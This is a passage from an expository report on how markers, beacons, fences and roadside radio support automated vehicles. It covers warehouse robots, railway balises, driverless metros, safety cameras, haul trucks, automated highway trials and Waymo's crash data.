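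*Enhancing Pavement-Encoded Signages for Precise Driving Automation* (2026) reports field tests of patterned electromagnetic strips on the pavement at speeds from 15 to 55 miles per hour. A vehicle reads the strips with a magnetometer, a sensor that measures magnetic fields. Like buried magnets, the strips don't depend on light, and unlike paint, they can carry a message.

Lane markings also have no standard detection algorithm comparable to the reference algorithm for barcodes, which lets a printer check a barcode without knowing which scanner a shop will use. Nayak, Pike and Rathinam (2022), in *Effect of Pavement Markings on Machine Vision Used in ADAS Functions*, found no standards or benchmarks for judging either lane markings or the programs that detect them. In response to an earlier version of this claim, the Norwegian paper states that European and Nordic standards for the markings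 exist, but it agrees that machine vision needs its own standards.

### What current systems use

Most current lane systems find the lane with neural networks trained on labelled pictures of roads. Where the paint is faint, the networks can use kerbs, other traffic and the shape of the scene. Software then usually fits a smooth curve to the result and tracks it from picture to picture, much as Dickmanns's program did. The Norwegian car combined its camera with wheel and motion sensors. Some systems add a detailed map, which can identify the line the camera sees, since painted lines carry no identifying marks.

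Hand-defined rules remain useful for measuring the road itself. Biermeier and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned and hand-designed features gave comparable results for simple objects such as lane lines. They chose explicit rules because anyone can see why a line passed or failed. A highway department could use the same rules to set a written limit for new paint, but a particular car's network might still miss a line that scored well.

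## Operating records of warehouses, railways and other closed sites

Some warehouses, metros and mines use markers and control who and what may enter. Their machines have run far longer than any laboratory test or road survey, but the operators publish few details of what went wrong.

### Codes on a warehouse floor

Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, made low robots that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker who picks out the goods. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) write in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* that the first permanent installation was in the summer of 2006 and that a large distribution centre needs 500 or more vehicles.

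A warehouse robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, with an error that grows as it drives. Its camera corrects the estimate whenever it reads a fiducial marker, a code stuck to the floor. Suppose the codes are one metre apart and the camera can read a code up to 4 centimetres off centre. A robot that starts centred on one code with its heading wrong by one degree drifts sideways by 1.7 centimetres per metre, so it can still read the next code. If that code is too scuffed to read, the robot passes the following one 3.5 centimetres off centre and can still correct its position. If it misses two in a row, it passes too far from the third to read it and has to stop. Misreads are fairly easy to catch because the software can compare each code with the one expected next and reject a number from the far side of the building.

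According to Amazon, its Hercules robot still reads a grid of encoded floor markers to find its position and locate shelves, and takes overall direction from central planning software. That software can keep robots apart by never sending two to the same place at once, so a robot can avoid the others without recognising them, provided they are where the software has directed them to be.

### People on the robot floor

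The robots' plan does not account for people walking onto the floor, so Amazon confines Hercules and the larger Titan to areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Specialists have to go in to pick up fallen goods or fetch a broken robot. Previously, they had to mark out a zone in the software for the robots to avoid before entering.

An electronic vest replaced that step. According to TechYes' *Amazon robot warehouse tech vest utility belt safety*, robots detect the vest from farther away than they could detect the person, and change their routes to avoid it. Amazon had introduced it at more than 25 sites within about a year. The vest turns a person into a marked object, which is much easier to specify than a pedestrian, but the site has to make sure everyone inside wears a working one. Hercules also has a forward-facing 3D camera to distinguish people, shelves and other robots.

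*Time-of-flight localization* (Cohn and Stubbs, 2018), an Amazon patent, describes a system that times a signal to measure a worker's distance from a robot and inhibits the robot if the distance is too short. If the signal is radio, it travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of ten billionths of a second in a one-way measurement changes the measured distance by 3 metres. An engineer can add that error to the safety distance. The patent doesn't establish that any warehouse uses the method.

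Amazon's Proteus, announced in June 2022, works outside fenced areas. Mui (2022) reports in *The Amazon robots are here* that it can operate alongside people, and Amazon says it moves freely through a site and uses sensors to avoid objects in front of it. Proteus can therefore go where nobody has cleared the floor, but it has to detect any object in its way.

Robots of this kind usually compensate with low speed. In Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot*, Brennan, an industry specialist who had a client experimenting with them, said that they move more slowly than people and stop at obstacles, so a box left in an aisle can hold up everything behind it. Stopping is the fail-safe response, but it reduces the warehouse's throughput. Amazon has continued with the design. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*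 (2026) covers an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, and Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for its European deployment.

### A million carriers and a few thousand arms

Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when its network covered more than 300 facilities. By October 2026 it had more than a million robots. Most of them transport things, and only thousands are robot arms that handle goods or parcels. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, gave these figures to Ars Technica, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

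The arms have a harder perceptual task than the carriers, because a carrier needs the position of a shelf that Amazon built and labelled, while an arm has to find a way to grip one item in a crowded compartment. Huxiu reports that Vulcan, an arm that picks from the highest and lowest compartments, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. Those attempts exclude the roughly 19.4% of requests that it passed to people because it could not plan a way to get the item out. The two figures imply that Vulcan completed about 73% of requests. Each failure may send the whole set of shelves on an extra trip to a human picker.

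The difference in numbers is only weak evidence that engineered surroundings make automation easier to expand. A warehouse may need many carriers for each arm even if both work perfectly, and gripping is a mechanical problem as well as a visual one. The fleet count also doesn't measure the rate of misreads, lost robots or collisions. It does show that floor codes are cheap and dependable enough for a company to keep buying robots that rely on them.

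### Beacons between the rails

Railways use balises, flat beacons fixed between the rails, as markers that need no light. The standard European type, the Eurobalise, needs no battery because an antenna under the train powers it by radio. It sends back a stored message for as long as the antenna is overhead.

A long Eurobalise message has 1,023 bits, including 830 data bits and 85 check bits. The check bits work on the same principle as those in printed codes. At about 564,000 bits per second, one message takes 1.8 milliseconds to send. A train at 300 kilometres per hour moves 15 centimetres in that time, so its antenna receives the whole message six times if it stays in range for a metre. The data identify the balise and may include gradients, speed limits and the distance to the next balise.

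Between balises, the train uses the rotation of its wheels and other sensors to measure how far it has travelled. Wheels slip when the train accelerates and slide when it brakes, so the error grows. The European train control system requires the error to stay within 5 metres plus 5% of the distance travelled since the last reference balise. This allows an error of up to 15 metres in either direction after 200 metres, and up to 55 metres after 1,000 metres. The next balise removes the accumulated part of the error.

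The control system then uses the worse end of the range for each purpose. It places the front of the train as far forward as it could be when calculating when to brake, and the rear as far back as it could be when checking whether the track behind is free. Loos and Platzer suggested the same kind of margin for their traffic light. The railway can reduce its margin by installing more balises.

A balise that fails to transmit could be dangerous, because a train cannot react to a message it never receives. Railways deal with this by linking balises, so that one transmits the expected location of the next. If the train hasn't detected the next balise by the end of the window allowed for error in the train's estimated position, the train can apply the brakes. A program can therefore detect a missing balise with a distance check, but only if an earlier balise has transmitted its expected location.

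### Platform doors

A balise gives a train's position but does not detect people on the track. At 20 metres per second, a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop. Even a perfect obstacle detector could not stop it before it reached someone who fell from the platform 100 metres ahead. Platform doors prevent such falls by opening only when a train is standing behind them. In a tunnel with no level crossings, the doors and locked access gates exclude nearly everything a driver would otherwise have to watch for.

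A few cases remain, such as a tool that a maintenance crew left on the rails or a passenger caught between the train and the platform doors. The doors also need their own controller. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) describes controllers built from a formal model and proven to behave correctly as long as none of their components fails. A controller must detect that a train has stopped at the platform, so if a faulty sensor detects a train that isn't there, the proof does not rule out the doors opening onto an empty track.

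### What the Line 14 proof covers

Paris opened Line 14 of its metro in October 1998, with platform doors and no drivers. Engineers wrote its safety-critical software, known as Météor, with the B method, in which they prove a program correct while they build it. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the software as a successful application of B in a large project.

As a simplified example of the method, suppose a program admits trains to sections of track and records which train holds each section. The engineers state an invariant, a condition that must always be true. Here, it is that no section in the record has two trains. They then define the operation "admit train *t* to section *s*" and allow it only when the record lists *s* as free. Finally, they prove that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. Proving the same for every other operation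 shows that the program can never break the invariant.

This first version leaves out how the program stores its data or searches the record. The engineers add these details in steps and prove at each step that the new version does only what the previous one permits. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a translator to convert it. For Line 14, *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports more than 110,000 lines of B models, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, reported about 27,800 proofs. A program found most of them, and people had to guide it through about 8%.

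The proofs concern the program's record of the tunnel, and the accuracy of that record depends on the equipment. If a track sensor wrongly reports a section as free, the program may admit a second train while its invariant remains true. The platoon proofs checked with COSPAN have the same gap. The metro also relies on its beacons being where the map shows them and its brakes being as strong as the engineers assumed. To detect faults in the computer itself, Météor used a coded processor, which stores each number with extra information used to check for corrupted calculations.

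A proof also can't establish that the engineers specified the right thing. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, by Boulanger and Gallardo, describes the separate validation run by the Paris transport authority, RATP. Its team for the fixed equipment drew up properties the software had to satisfy and derived lists of tests to run on the finished program. Such tests can expose a requirement that the formal specification left out or got wrong.

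### Twenty-five years without a driver

In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY credits the B method with over 25 years of reliability on the line. The company sells services based on the method and gives no counts of journeys, faults or emergency stops. It also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time", which suggests that it needed some correction.

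The record also covers more than one system. According to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, the line has moved to a more advanced train control system based on continuous radio communication, so only the years since the change are evidence about the newer system.

Even an operating record with no dangerous failures would be too short to confirm the safety target by itself. If 20 trains ran 18 hours a day for 25 years, they would accumulate about 3.3 million train-hours. If none of them failed dangerously, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be about one per 1.1 million train-hours. The highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, requires fewer than one per 100 million hours, so the record would have to be about 90 times longer. The evidence for SIL 4 therefore has to come mainly from the proofs, the coded processor and the analysis of the equipment.

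### A camera that watches a pattern

An assessor certifying a device has to judge it before it has any operating record. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a technical specification from the international body for electrical standards, covers cameras that stop a machine when someone enters a danger zone. The camera faces a fixed, regular pattern, such as a black-and-white chequerboard, that forms the background of the whole zone. Anything that blocks the camera's view of part of the pattern counts as a detection.

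The rule detects anything that hides the pattern, which avoids the difficulty of defining a person in pixels. IEC states that detection requires no information about the object's thickness, shape, surface or location, and excludes devices that have to classify what they detect. Polly could mistake an object as bright as the carpet for clear floor, but no plain colour blends into a chequerboard, because even a black or white object hides squares of the other colour. The specification suggests that the smallest detectable object should be at least three times as wide as a pattern element. With 10-millimetre squares, such an object covers an area equal to nine of them.

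An object could still go undetected if it carried the same pattern in the right place, and the IEC requires suppliers to consider camouflage when they choose test objects. At a minimum, they must consider a black surface that reflects less than 5% of light, a white one that reflects 80% to 90%, and retroreflective material like that on safety clothing. The objects range from thin cylinders, which represent fingers, to a 200-millimetre sphere, which represents the thickness of a body. In one test, the object stays for 96 hours where it contrasts least with the pattern.

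The specification also covers changes in the surroundings. The camera must keep working while the light on the pattern is between 100 and 1,500 lux. Outside that range it may stop the machine needlessly, but it must not leave the machine running when it can no longer detect people. The same applies if the pattern fades, dirt covers the lens or someone moves the pattern. If dirt only weakens detection, however, the device has five seconds to respond. The requirement therefore accepts a short period of reduced protection, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the tests, would cover 8 metres.

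IEC considers only "type 3" devices, one step below the strictest type, and its working group recommended independent expert review because so much depends on specialised analysis. SICK's *V300 Work Station Extended* (2026) describes a similar type 3 camera that watches an area bounded by reflective tape and responds in 20 milliseconds. The data sheet cites the general standard for protective devices but not the specification for reference patterns. If the machine needs another 300 milliseconds to stop, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels about half a metre before it stops, so the camera has to guard an area at least that deep.

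### A floor-code reader rated SIL 3

The German manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs sells a reader for warehouse vehicles that achieves SIL 3 with a single camera and a printed tape. The company's *Safety Revolutionized* (2018) reports that TÜV, the German technical inspection association, rejected several earlier designs. The approved design has a red and a blue Data Matrix code printed on top of each other. The blue and black areas are visible under red light, and the red and black areas under blue light, according to the company's *Data Matrix Positioning System for Automated Guided Vehicles (AGV)* (2020). The reader therefore gets two codes from the same piece of tape and checks them against each other, since a fault that corrupts one reading is unlikely to produce a matching error in the other.

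The published failure rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 92 million hours. To calculate it, engineers list how each component can fail, take its failure rate from a reference table, and work out which failures are dangerous and how many of those the device detects itself. The manual also gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 104.74 years, which is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The published hourly rate is a hundredth of that, as it would be if the self-checks caught 99% of dangerous faults. The rating therefore depends heavily on the device's internal checks, including the comparison of the two colours.

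SIL 3 allows up to one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, but such limits apply to the entire safety-related system, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*. The reader accounts for about 11% of the allowance, and the rest is left for the controller, wiring and brakes. If 1,000 vehicles each ran 6,000 hours a year, their readers would together have one dangerous failure about every 15 years. At the same rate, a million vehicles would have about 65 a year.

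A device's SIL rating depends on its failure rate, how it is built, and how well it tolerates and detects faults. The SICK camera is rated only SIL 2, even though its rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is about half the reader's.

The reader's safety-checked position is much less precise than its ordinary one. In normal use, the reader measures position to within 0.2 millimetres from where the code appears in the picture. The safety check covers only the number in the code, and the code could be anywhere in the part of the view where the reader can decode it. At a reading distance of 100 millimetres, the safety-checked position is therefore uncertain by up to about 72 millimetres either way. The safety function can also take 165 milliseconds to respond, during which a vehicle at the maximum speed of 8 metres per second travels 1.3 metres. A designer who wants to guarantee a distance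 between vehicles has to allow for both.

The analysis assumes that component failure rates are constant, that the connected controller reacts properly to reported errors, and that the user handles power failures. Pepperl+Fuchs also warns that no code may appear twice in a plant and that a reader that comes loose can shift every position it reports. If the tape is missing or the lens is dirty, the reader marks its position as invalid, and the plant's software must stop the vehicle or respond in another way. The 92-million-hour figure covers the electronics, not installation errors such as tape placed in the wrong aisle.

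### Haul trucks in an open mine

Mines have applied the same approach outdoors, where dust and rain make cameras hard to rely on. Komatsu's driverless trucks began commercial work at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile in 2008. Such trucks find their position by satellite and follow roads on a digital map. Bulldozers, pickups and other vehicles with drivers may enter the automated area only if they carry equipment that determines their position and sends it by radio. The trucks can then keep clear of these vehicles without having to recognise them in camera images.

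The distance a truck must keep from a pickup depends on the age of the pickup's last message. A pickup travelling at 60 kilometres per hour may have moved 17 metres for every second since that message. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs another 48 metres to stop. If the messages stop, the system can halt nearby trucks, much as a train brakes when it does not detect an expected balise.

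The trucks also carry radar and laser scanners to detect solid objects in their path, such as boulders, that have no radio. A truck that stops for a harmless heap of dirt is less of a problem in a mine than on a motorway. Mine operators can also keep the public out and have staff clear and regrade the roads.

Caterpillar, another manufacturer, has reported over 100 million kilometres of automated haulage without a lost-time injury attributed to the automation. If the report is accurate, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one such injury per 33 million kilometres. The count excludes collisions that hurt nobody, and it covers mines that control entry and train everyone inside.

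### Separating the marker from the fence

The sites in these records usually have both fences and markers, so an engineer cannot tell from the records how much each contributes to a good result. Measuring the contribution of the floor codes would require running the same robots without a fence, which no responsible operator would do. Comparing Proteus with Hercules doesn't isolate it either, because the two robots differ in speed, sensors and tasks as well as in where they work.

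Metros allow better comparisons. RATP fitted platform doors to Line 1 in Paris between 2009 and 2011, while drivers still ran the trains, and began introducing driverless trains in November 2011. Counts of people struck or found on the track in each period could separate the effect of the doors from that of the automation. Nuremberg has run driverless trains since 2008 at platforms without doors, where sensors monitor the track and stop trains if something falls onto it. The trains still use position markers, but the sensors replace part of the physical barrier, so Nuremberg's false alarms and missed objects would show what a railway loses by leaving out the doors.

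## Operating records of equipped lanes and roadside signals

Unlike a metro operator, which can lock every gate to its tracks, a road agency has to admit cars it neither owns nor maintains and let them leave at every exit. Engineers have still equipped ordinary roads for automated vehicles, most ambitiously in San Diego in August 1997.

### Eight cars over buried magnets

The National Automated Highway System Consortium, a US government-funded group of companies, universities and public agencies, ran 21 automated vehicles on 7.6 miles (12 kilometres) of carpool lanes on Interstate 15. Eight were Buicks that travelled as a platoon. The platoon's designers worked at PATH, the Berkeley programme that had earlier used COSPAN to check its manoeuvre protocols.

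*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) reports that crews drilled a hole every 1.4 metres along the middle of the lane and sealed a permanent magnet in each with epoxy. The Berkeley team's brochure, California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, gives the spacing as 4 feet, or 1.2 metres. Magnetometers under the front and rear bumpers measured the field as the car passed over each magnet. A program removed the background field, compared the rest with a stored map of a magnet's field to find how far the car was from the lane centre, and steered the car with a motor on the steering column. PATH puts the steering error at less than three inches.

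A magnetometer detects only what is under the car, so the magnets' polarity supplied the warning of a bend. Each magnet could store one bit, depending on whether its north or south pole faced up, and a row of magnets could encode the shape of the road ahead, a milepost or an exit. At 60 miles per hour a car passes 19 magnets a second, so a 20-bit message takes about a second to read and occupies 28 metres of road. A railway balise transmits data much faster, but the slower rate is enough for information that doesn't change, such as the radius of a bend.

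PATH's brochure adds that the steering works equally well in rain, snow and poor visibility. This is plausible, since water and snow barely affect a magnet's field, but San Diego's August weather did not test the claim.

Each car measured the gap to the one ahead by radar and received speeds and accelerations by radio 50 times a second. For two cars, Rajamani, Choi and colleagues (2000), in *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon*, set the follower's acceleration to

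*a* = *a*ₚ − 2*ζωė* − *ω*²*e*.

Here *a*ₚ is the acceleration of the car ahead, *e* is how much too close the follower is, and *ė* is how fast that error is growing. The constants *ω* and *ζ* determine how strongly and how smoothly the follower corrects.

A longer platoon also needs string stability, meaning that errors in the gap must not grow from one car to the next. If each error were 10% larger than the one ahead, a 10-centimetre error in the first gap would grow to 18 centimetres in the last. Rajamani and colleagues prevent this by having every car also respond to the leader's speed and acceleration. PATH reports that the cars kept their 6.5-metre gaps to within 10 centimetres while cruising and within 20 centimetres while speeding up or slowing down.

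PATH argues that such short gaps are safe because cars this close cannot build up much relative speed before they collide. If the car ahead brakes harder than its follower by *b*, and the gap is *d*, they collide at a relative speed of √(2*bd*). With *b* at 5 metres per second squared, that speed is 11 kilometres per hour for a 1-metre gap and 29 for a 6.5-metre gap. The argument is stronger for the 1-metre gaps in Berkeley's plans than for the gaps Berkeley demonstrated.

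### What the 588 runs measured

The demonstration and its trial days produced 588 automated runs and 4,468 automated miles. The run count includes 28 runs for each of the 21 vehicles, so the platoon made only 28 trips. The mileage is exactly 588 times the length of the road, which suggests that it was calculated rather than read from odometers. Dress rehearsals added another 3,511 miles.

The tally does not include how often the people in the driver's seats had to intervene. Even a flawless record over these 7,979 miles would be very weak evidence of safety, because human drivers on American city streets have only one injury crash about every 256,000 miles, by the benchmark that the robotaxi company Waymo uses. The runs are much better evidence of accuracy, because the cars measured their gaps many times a second.

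### Keeping obstacles out or detecting them

Carnegie Mellon University brought five vehicles to San Diego, including two city buses, and called them free agents. The vehicles steered with RALPH, a camera program that follows any visible feature that runs along the road, which was useful in California because raised dots replace many painted lines there. A forward radar with a range of 150 metres detected vehicles and obstacles, and RALPH's estimate of the road's curve helped assign each one to a lane.

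| | Berkeley | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|
| Lane position | Buried magnets | Camera |
| Obstacles | Barriers and inspection of loads keep them out | Sensors detect them |
| Other traffic | Automated vehicles only | Any vehicle |
| Driver | Must request control and wait | Can take over at any time |
| Way of introducing it | New lanes | One vehicle at a time |

Berkeley's choices follow from its aim of fitting more cars into each lane. By PATH's calculation, eight-car platoons 60 metres apart at 65 miles per hour would carry 5,700 cars an hour, or about 4,300 after an allowance for entering and leaving, compared with about 2,000 for human drivers. Nobody can react fast enough to take over at the short gaps within a platoon, so the system has to lock the driver out. A long platoon also blocks the on-ramps it passes, so merging cars need the right radio to coordinate with it. These requirements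 seemed acceptable because the Bay Area's congestion was concentrated on relatively few miles of wide urban freeway.

Few motorways around Pittsburgh were congested, and Carnegie Mellon put safety first. Accidents happen on every kind of road, but only 100,000 of the United States' roughly 4 million miles of road were limited-access, so equipping all the motorways would have left 97.5% of the network unchanged. A free agent, a car that senses its own surroundings, can also warn a human driver on a country lane. Thorpe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon concluded that each system might have its niche, with free agents arriving first and platoons later on selected lanes.

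Neither team tested its approach to obstacles under difficult conditions. Berkeley demonstrated no obstacle detection, and the carpool lanes had no intermediate ramps through which anything could enter. Carnegie Mellon's car detected an orange plastic barrel, steered around it and radioed its position to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors detected it. But the organisers had arranged the scenario to make lane changes easy, and a barrel in an open lane is far easier to detect than a child stepping out from between parked cars.

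### Why the programme ended

Congress asked for a prototype in 1991, and the Department of Transportation gave the consortium seven years to specify one preferred system. Thorpe and colleagues describe the programme as on schedule and within budget, but the department withdrew its funding within months of the demonstration. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), the department apparently wanted safety devices that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings, and the expiry of the 1991 funding law had left research short of money.

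The board's committee agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was too short to resolve the technical, social and institutional problems. It also objected that the consortium had to promote automated highways while judging objectively whether they could work. It said that deciding by consensus had made the consortium slow to change course, even when its own research supported doing so.

The committee reviewed the programme rather than the technology, so its verdict is not evidence that magnets or platoons fail. But the doubts it recorded would apply to any dedicated lane. People disagreed over whether reserving lanes was fair, companies feared liability, and planners expected jams where automated lanes joined ordinary roads. Some safety experts expected little benefit because urban freeways account for a relatively small share of the worst crashes. The committee still advised the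 department to keep exploring cooperation between vehicles and roadside equipment.

### Trucks on a buried cable

Westrack, a pavement test site in Nevada, ran automated trucks for far longer. Four trucks, each pulling three trailers, drove round a 2.9-kilometre oval to wear out 26 kinds of asphalt. A cable under the surface carried an audio-frequency signal, and coils under the front bumper measured how far the truck was to the left or right of the cable. The designers duplicated the coils, wires and steering motor windings, and kept computers out of the critical control loop.

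The trucks covered over 800,000 kilometres, or about 276,000 laps, and most of the trouble that Thorpe and colleagues describe came from the road. At one spot the crew had laid the cable slightly out of line. The trucks followed it and swayed in the same place on every lap until they wore grooves in the asphalt. Control became difficult, and the site had to repave that section and replace the cable. Elsewhere, the flexing asphalt dragged the cable a little way through its conduit each time a truck passed. The 25 centimetres of slack that the installers had left eventually ran out, and the cable snapped.

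Human drivers wander within a lane, which spreads the wear. An automated truck puts its wheels in the same place every time, so it can gradually shift the pavement, which its steering rule needs to stay in place. Duplicate coils help if one coil fails, but not if the pavement moves. The San Diego magnets each sat in their own hole and could not slide along the road, but cars that stay within three inches of the lane centre would probably also wear grooves. A demonstration lasting a few weeks was too short to reveal this wear.

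The trucks also overshot at the start and end of each corner because the cable gave no preview of the road ahead, a problem that polarity codes address. In San Diego, Ohio State University used another solution, a lane tape containing slotted foil that reflects a car's radar from several metres ahead.

Some busways need no sensors for steering. On the O-Bahn in Adelaide and in Essen, rollers beside the front wheels run along concrete rails and steer the bus. Thorpe and colleagues thought this method works well with one entrance, one exit and a well-maintained fleet, but would be hard to extend to general traffic.

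### A magnet-guided bus in live traffic

In 2008 PATH installed its magnets along 0.9 miles of a bus route on a public street in San Leandro, California, and automated the steering of an 18-metre articulated bus (Tan, Bu and colleagues, 2009, *Field Demonstration and Tests of Lane Assist/Guidance and Precision Docking Technology*). The bus made 192 runs without a control system failure. The team was still changing the system during the first 97, so only the last 95 tested the final version. With no failures in 95 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% per run.

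In the 35 runs with complete data, the steering kept the bus's distance from its intended path to a standard deviation of 10.5 centimetres along the route and 0.7 centimetres at the stops. The steering at the stops was precise enough for a wheelchair user to roll aboard.

The magnets marked the bus's path but not obstacles beside it. One utility pole was 6 inches from the kerb, so a bus that docked perfectly could still hit it with its mirror. Storm drains and the slope of the road pushed the bus sideways, and on one recorded run it had to avoid a cyclist. Tan and colleagues therefore say that switching between automatic and manual steering must be easy in mixed traffic. A magnet-guided bus began carrying passengers in Eugene, Oregon, in 2013 under a federal pilot programme.

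### How a traffic light reports its colour

Magnets answer the question of where the vehicle is. Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) radio can answer a different one, whether the light is red. The usual sequence has six steps:

1. The controller that switches the lamps passes their state to a radio at the junction.
2. The radio broadcasts a signal phase and timing message, typically ten times a second. For each signal group, meaning a set of lamps that always change together, it gives the current colour and an estimate of when it will change.
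3. The radio also broadcasts a map of the junction, typically once a second. The map describes each lane as a chain of points and lists the turns allowed from it, with the number of the signal group that controls each turn.
4. The radio signs its messages with a secret key and attaches a certificate from an authority that vehicles trust.
5. The vehicle checks the signature, the certificate and the time. A message fails this check if anyone has altered a single bit or is replaying an old recording.
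6. The vehicle works out its own position, finds the lane on the map that contains it, and looks up the signal group for the turn it intends to make.

A car going straight on in lane 2 might look up which signal applies and find that signal group 4 controls its movement and will stay red for at least another six seconds. This exact lookup replaces the perceptual task of finding the right lamp in a camera image, and engineers can specify and test every step of it.

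The car still has to know which lane it is in. Suppose it is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and the sideways error of its satellite receiver has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The measured position then falls in a neighbouring lane 8% of the time. If that lane has a green arrow while the car's own lane has a red light, the car reads the wrong colour from a valid message. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to about 0.05%. Lane lines or magnets can provide that accuracy, so V2I radio works best on a road that also has good markers.

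A valid signature shows who sent a message, provided that the key stays secret and the signature scheme is secure, but the message can still be wrong. If a crew repaints the lanes and nobody updates the map, the radio will keep sending the old map with a valid signature.

A green light does not mean that the junction is empty, because a pedestrian may still be crossing or another driver may run a red light. Some cities mount cameras and laser scanners on poles to detect road users and broadcast the detections. A fixed camera has an advantage over one on a car because its background hardly changes and engineers can test it in the one place where it will work. But the program that interprets its images is usually a learned classifier, so "pedestrian" still has no hand-written definition.

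### Equipped roads today

Governments now mostly equip existing lanes instead of building separate ones. In March 2025, Japan's transport ministry and a motorway operator began running a priority lane for automated trucks on weekday nights, along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway between Numazu and Hamamatsu. Roadside radios help the trucks merge and warn them of hazards ahead. In 2024, Michigan's transportation department and the company Cavnue opened a three-mile pilot on Interstate 94, the first part of a planned corridor between Detroit and Ann Arbor. The lane stayed open to all drivers. The roughly 100-kilometre expressway from Beijing to Xiong'an was designed with two inner lanes in each direction that can be reserved for automated vehicles.

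Only the first of these lanes routinely gives automated vehicles priority, and none resembles the sealed lane Berkeley had in mind. The closest match is a busway in north-eastern Japan. After the 2011 tsunami, the railway company JR East converted part of its Kesennuma line into a bus-only road, and since December 2022 it has run an automated bus over magnetic markers on a 4.8-kilometre section. The railway already had its own right of way, so JR East did not have to take a lane from other traffic.

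Roadside radio is spreading on a larger scale. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation awarded $60 million to projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah, and set a goal of equipping a quarter of the traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. China named 20 pilot cities or groups of cities the same year. Beijing's plan covered about 6,050 junctions for 9.9 billion yuan, or 1.6 million yuan (roughly $230,000) per junction, although the total also includes networks and computing centres.

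These figures measure construction, and showing that the lanes are safe would take a great deal of driving. Vehicles on a lane would have to cover about 770,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its injury crash rate is lower than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. That is about 12,000 trips along the Japanese lane, or 256,000 along the Michigan pilot. The true requirement is higher because people crash less often per mile on motorways than on city streets.

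### Driverless cars on ordinary streets

Waymo's robotaxis follow the approach Carnegie Mellon argued for in 1997. They carry cameras, radar and laser scanners, interpret the data largely with learned classifiers, and drive among people on streets not equipped for them. By the end of June 2026 they had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, about 34,000 times the automated mileage on Interstate 15. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

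Independent researchers found a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police.

The second figure required some judgement, because companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and judged only 22% serious enough to count. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction is between about 59% and 75%. Even if the researchers had wrongly dismissed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the reduction would still be 36%.

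The choice of human benchmark matters more in individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes, up to March 2026, show the larger reduction in San Francisco, at 90% compared with 72% in Phoenix. Its cars had similar rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.57 and 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, but the human benchmarks were 2.03 and 7.25. Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, while IIHS used whole urban areas. That probably explains part of the reversal, as do the different kinds of crash counted.

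Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction up to March would still be about 73%, instead of 82%. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, compared with an expected 50. Deaths are even rarer, and at the average American rate human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

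These results cover only one company because its competitors don't publish their mileage. They also reflect the whole service, so a low crash rate could come from good perception, cautious driving or never being drunk or tired, and crash counts can't separate these causes. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A detailed map is also an assumption about the environment. The results do show that a car can crash less often than human drivers on city streets without relying on magnets, reserved lanes or a formal definition of a pedestrian.

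The same data suggest that radio messages from traffic lights could do little to make Waymo's cars safer. At the human rate, those cars would have been in about 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections by March 2026. They were in 13, and a radio message about the light would not have stopped another driver from running a red. Human drivers still crash at the higher rate, so warnings in ordinary cars could prevent far more crashes.

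Both studies exclude freeways, the kind of road that the consortium equipped in San Diego. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after some had entered closed lanes and construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway driving in all 15 of its American markets. Roadside radio could help, because a road agency knows which lanes it has closed. The crew that sets out the cones could broadcast the limits of the closure, as long as someone updates the message whenever the cones move.

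## Reports of accidents, outages and tampering

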